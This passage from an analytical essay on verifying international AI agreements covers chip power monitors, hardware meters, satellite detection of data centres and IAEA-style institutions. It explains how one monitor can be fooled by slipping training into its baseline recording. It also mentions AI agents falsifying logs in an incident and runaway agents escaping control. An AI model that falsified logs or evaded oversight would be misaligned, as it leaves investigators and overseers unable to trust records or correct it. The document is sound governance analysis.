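Governments could try to make civilian and military uses of AI easier to tell apart. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, warns that general-purpose models make it easier to turn civilian AI to military use, and draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted systems easier to distinguish. One way would be to require the armed forces to run their AI only at separate sites, much as India divided its reactors into civil and military lists. Armed forces found using a civil data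 centre would then be breaking the agreement, whatever they were doing there. This would simplify inspections, but it would not restrict what the armed forces did at their own sites.

### How ready is the monitoring equipment?

Baker and colleagues identify six methods of checking an agreement. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human methods fairly soon, but much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

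Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such sensor. A coil clamped to the power supply of a single NVIDIA chip recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of the declared work (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with ordinary use, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

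The program didn't need examples of cheating. This is an advantage because detectors that learn from examples can fail against disguises those examples didn't include. Kimpson reports that a detector Rahman and Tajdari built earlier in 2026 identified training with 98 per cent accuracy, but detected only 43 per cent of it under one unfamiliar disguise.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the new monitor. The monitor needs a recording of only the declared work, but an operator could run some training while inspectors make that recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would have had no warning from extra alarms on honest work, and testing the monitor with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still detected that.

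The experiment used one chip and a small model, and scaling it up would be hard. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips before reacting, but they would still need a much lower error rate than the experiment demonstrated. The monitor also only distinguishes training a model from running one, and was not designed to detect whether the use is civilian or military.

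Measuring computation inside the chip could be more precise, but it would take longer to be ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, they would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. NVIDIA chips already have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, and an operator might be able to tamper with them.

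Ansari argues that a meter need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle. But a rival may distrust the checking device, because it could contain a backdoor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a group of chips did without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to analyse that evidence to decide whether the operator had kept the rules.

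Governments that don't want to wait could accept cruder controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would provide for continuous on-site verification and allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, so that inspectors could tell training from use. Operators would have to switch off the chips where these checks gave too little assurance. These measures would make large secret training runs much harder, but would burden industry heavily. The draft targets dangerous training and lets operators run finished models, so it would not separate civil from military use either.

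### Data centres that nobody declared

Monitoring declared sites has limited value if a government can build others in secret. A data centre with 10,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which are too few to establish the exact detection limit.

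The 5,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 5 megawatts, below that line. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Sales records help to fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. In the unlikely case that one government held all of those and could connect them, it could finish the 5 × 10^26 run in about two weeks.

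Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory and monitor them at declared sites, but would be most likely to fail at finding hidden sites. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and political resistance may stop an agreement long before the limits of satellite imagery matter.

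### Named risks, whoever runs the system

Rival governments could instead choose a few dangers they both fear and apply the same safeguards to every system that might cause them. For instance, they could agree not to let anyone widely deploy a powerful model before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. If the rule covered an army's models as well as a company's, inspectors wouldn't need to tell civil from military use. The nuclear locks of the 1960s followed a similar logic, since they guarded against unauthorised launch, a danger that came from the weapons themselves.

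Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, which is hard when developers can change a model quickly. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison prohibits further training of a finished model with 10^23 operations or more. The 5,000 diverted chips could do that much training in about 14 hours, so a developer could change a model overnight after it passed its test.

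Choosing the test is difficult too. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect proof that a model scored below a set limit would not show that it was safe, because the test might measure the wrong thing. Access to classified models is probably the greatest obstacle. A government that lets a rival test them reveals what they can do, but if it tests them itself, the rival has to trust the result. If both governments exempt classified systems for this reason, the agreement again covers only civil AI.

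An "if-then commitment" is one way to write such a rule. Developers may continue as long as tests show that their models lack certain dangerous abilities. If a model reaches an agreed trigger, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, its developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Governments that disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still sign, because those that think it is far off don't expect to give anything up soon.

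The trigger is meant to be AI's equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, though a capability test is much less exact than a measurement of uranium enrichment. The burden would also fall more heavily on the country with the most advanced AI, which will normally reach a trigger first and may have to pause while its rival catches up. That country could accept this if it feared the danger more than losing its lead, or if it could prepare the safeguards in advance.

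### Rules about what a rival does

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did. The Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, which an enemy could observe, but let governments keep the means of making them. An AI agreement could similarly prohibit attacks on hospitals, power stations or nuclear command systems, regardless of which model carried them out or who trained it.

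Such a rule doesn't require inspections, but the victim has to identify the attacker. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if punished. If victims identify the attacker half the time, the expected loss is 20 and the attack isn't worthwhile. If they succeed only one time in five, the expected loss is 8 and the attack is worthwhile. AI agents that falsify logs make identification harder, as happened to investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

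The rule could make each government answerable for AI systems run from its territory, whether or not anyone intended an attack. China would then not have to prove that an American company's runaway agents were acting on orders. It would only need to show that they came from the United States, which would owe it help and compensation. This would also give governments a reason to supervise their companies, but they might resist the rule because one careless laboratory could make its government liable for a disaster abroad.

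Behavioural rules suit harms that are limited and might happen again, because governments can respond to one violation to discourage the next. They are much less suited to catastrophes. If an AI system escaped human control and did irreversible damage, learning who had built it would come too late to help. *Dual Use Deception* argues that discovering violations only after the harm may be tolerable when inspections are unacceptable. This is reasonable for most cyberattacks, but not for the most extreme risks.

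### Chips for Peace and an IAEA for AI

Many writers have looked to nuclear history for an agreement that combines several of these designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), models its plan on Eisenhower's offer. Participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out. Another proposal, "NPT+", would allow a limited spread of advanced AI in return for rules on its use, with less intrusive monitoring.

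The proposal for an international agency modelled on the IAEA is more popular and more disputed. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) focuses on the IAEA's double task of promoting nuclear technology and controlling it. Promotion gives countries with little AI a reason to join, but it can also undermine control, since some evidence links the IAEA's technical projects to weapons programmes.

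Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA model on other grounds. They admire the agency for combining technical skill with political independence, and recall that in 2003 its head contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. They also argue that AI is tangible enough to inspect, because computing needs buildings, chips and electricity. That argument is strong for large training runs but weak for copied models, which need very little of any of these.

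Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison is a mistake. In their view, the nuclear system works as an export cartel whose members control materials that nobody else can easily get and supply only those who accept the rules. AI has no such material. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already moved advanced ones to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Export controls therefore slow the technology's spread but don't stop it. If freely available models are good enough for most military work, controlling the best chips will matter even less.

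The critics' arguments are strongest on military use and weakest on the largest models, whose developers still depend on a few chip suppliers. A cartel that lasts ten years might be worth having to manage the arrival of one dangerous capability, but it would be a poor basis for an institution meant to last as long as the IAEA.

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because it offers warnings and widens the range of ideas that governments will consider. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that preserves the leader's advantage. This is persuasive, but Hatz's review was likely to find the comparison useful because it included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who think the comparison is worthless seldom write such works.

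### What could a leading state offer?

In the 1950s the United States could offer reactors and fuel that most countries couldn't produce. American chips are the closest equivalent today. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American companies would sell more, and buyers who accepted monitoring would get chips for medicine or industry.

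Monitored chips could still help a rival's armed forces indirectly, as imported uranium could in India. Suppose a country has 300,000 chips of its own and uses 20,000 of them for military work. It then imports 100,000 monitored chips and, as promised, uses them only for civil work. The government can now move up to 100,000 of its own chips from civil to military use, raising the military total from 20,000 to as many as 120,000. As in India, this would matter only if a shortage had been limiting the military programme.

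Chips are also hard to take back. A buyer could expel the inspectors and keep using the hardware for years, unless the supplier had built in a reliable way to disable it. Access to an American model over the internet is easier to withdraw, because the supplier keeps both the chips and the weights. The recipient would also need a way to verify that it was getting the promised model and not a weaker one. A rival government would probably hesitate to rely on a service that Washington could monitor or switch off, especially if it had good models of its own.

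These offers would matter most to countries with few chips and no leading AI companies, and Atoms for Peace attracted similar customers. China needs the offers less. It has most consistently sought relief from export controls, which American officials regard as one of the main protections for their country's lead. If the United States eased those controls, it would give up part of its advantage in exchange for a promise about military use that its inspectors could not yet check.
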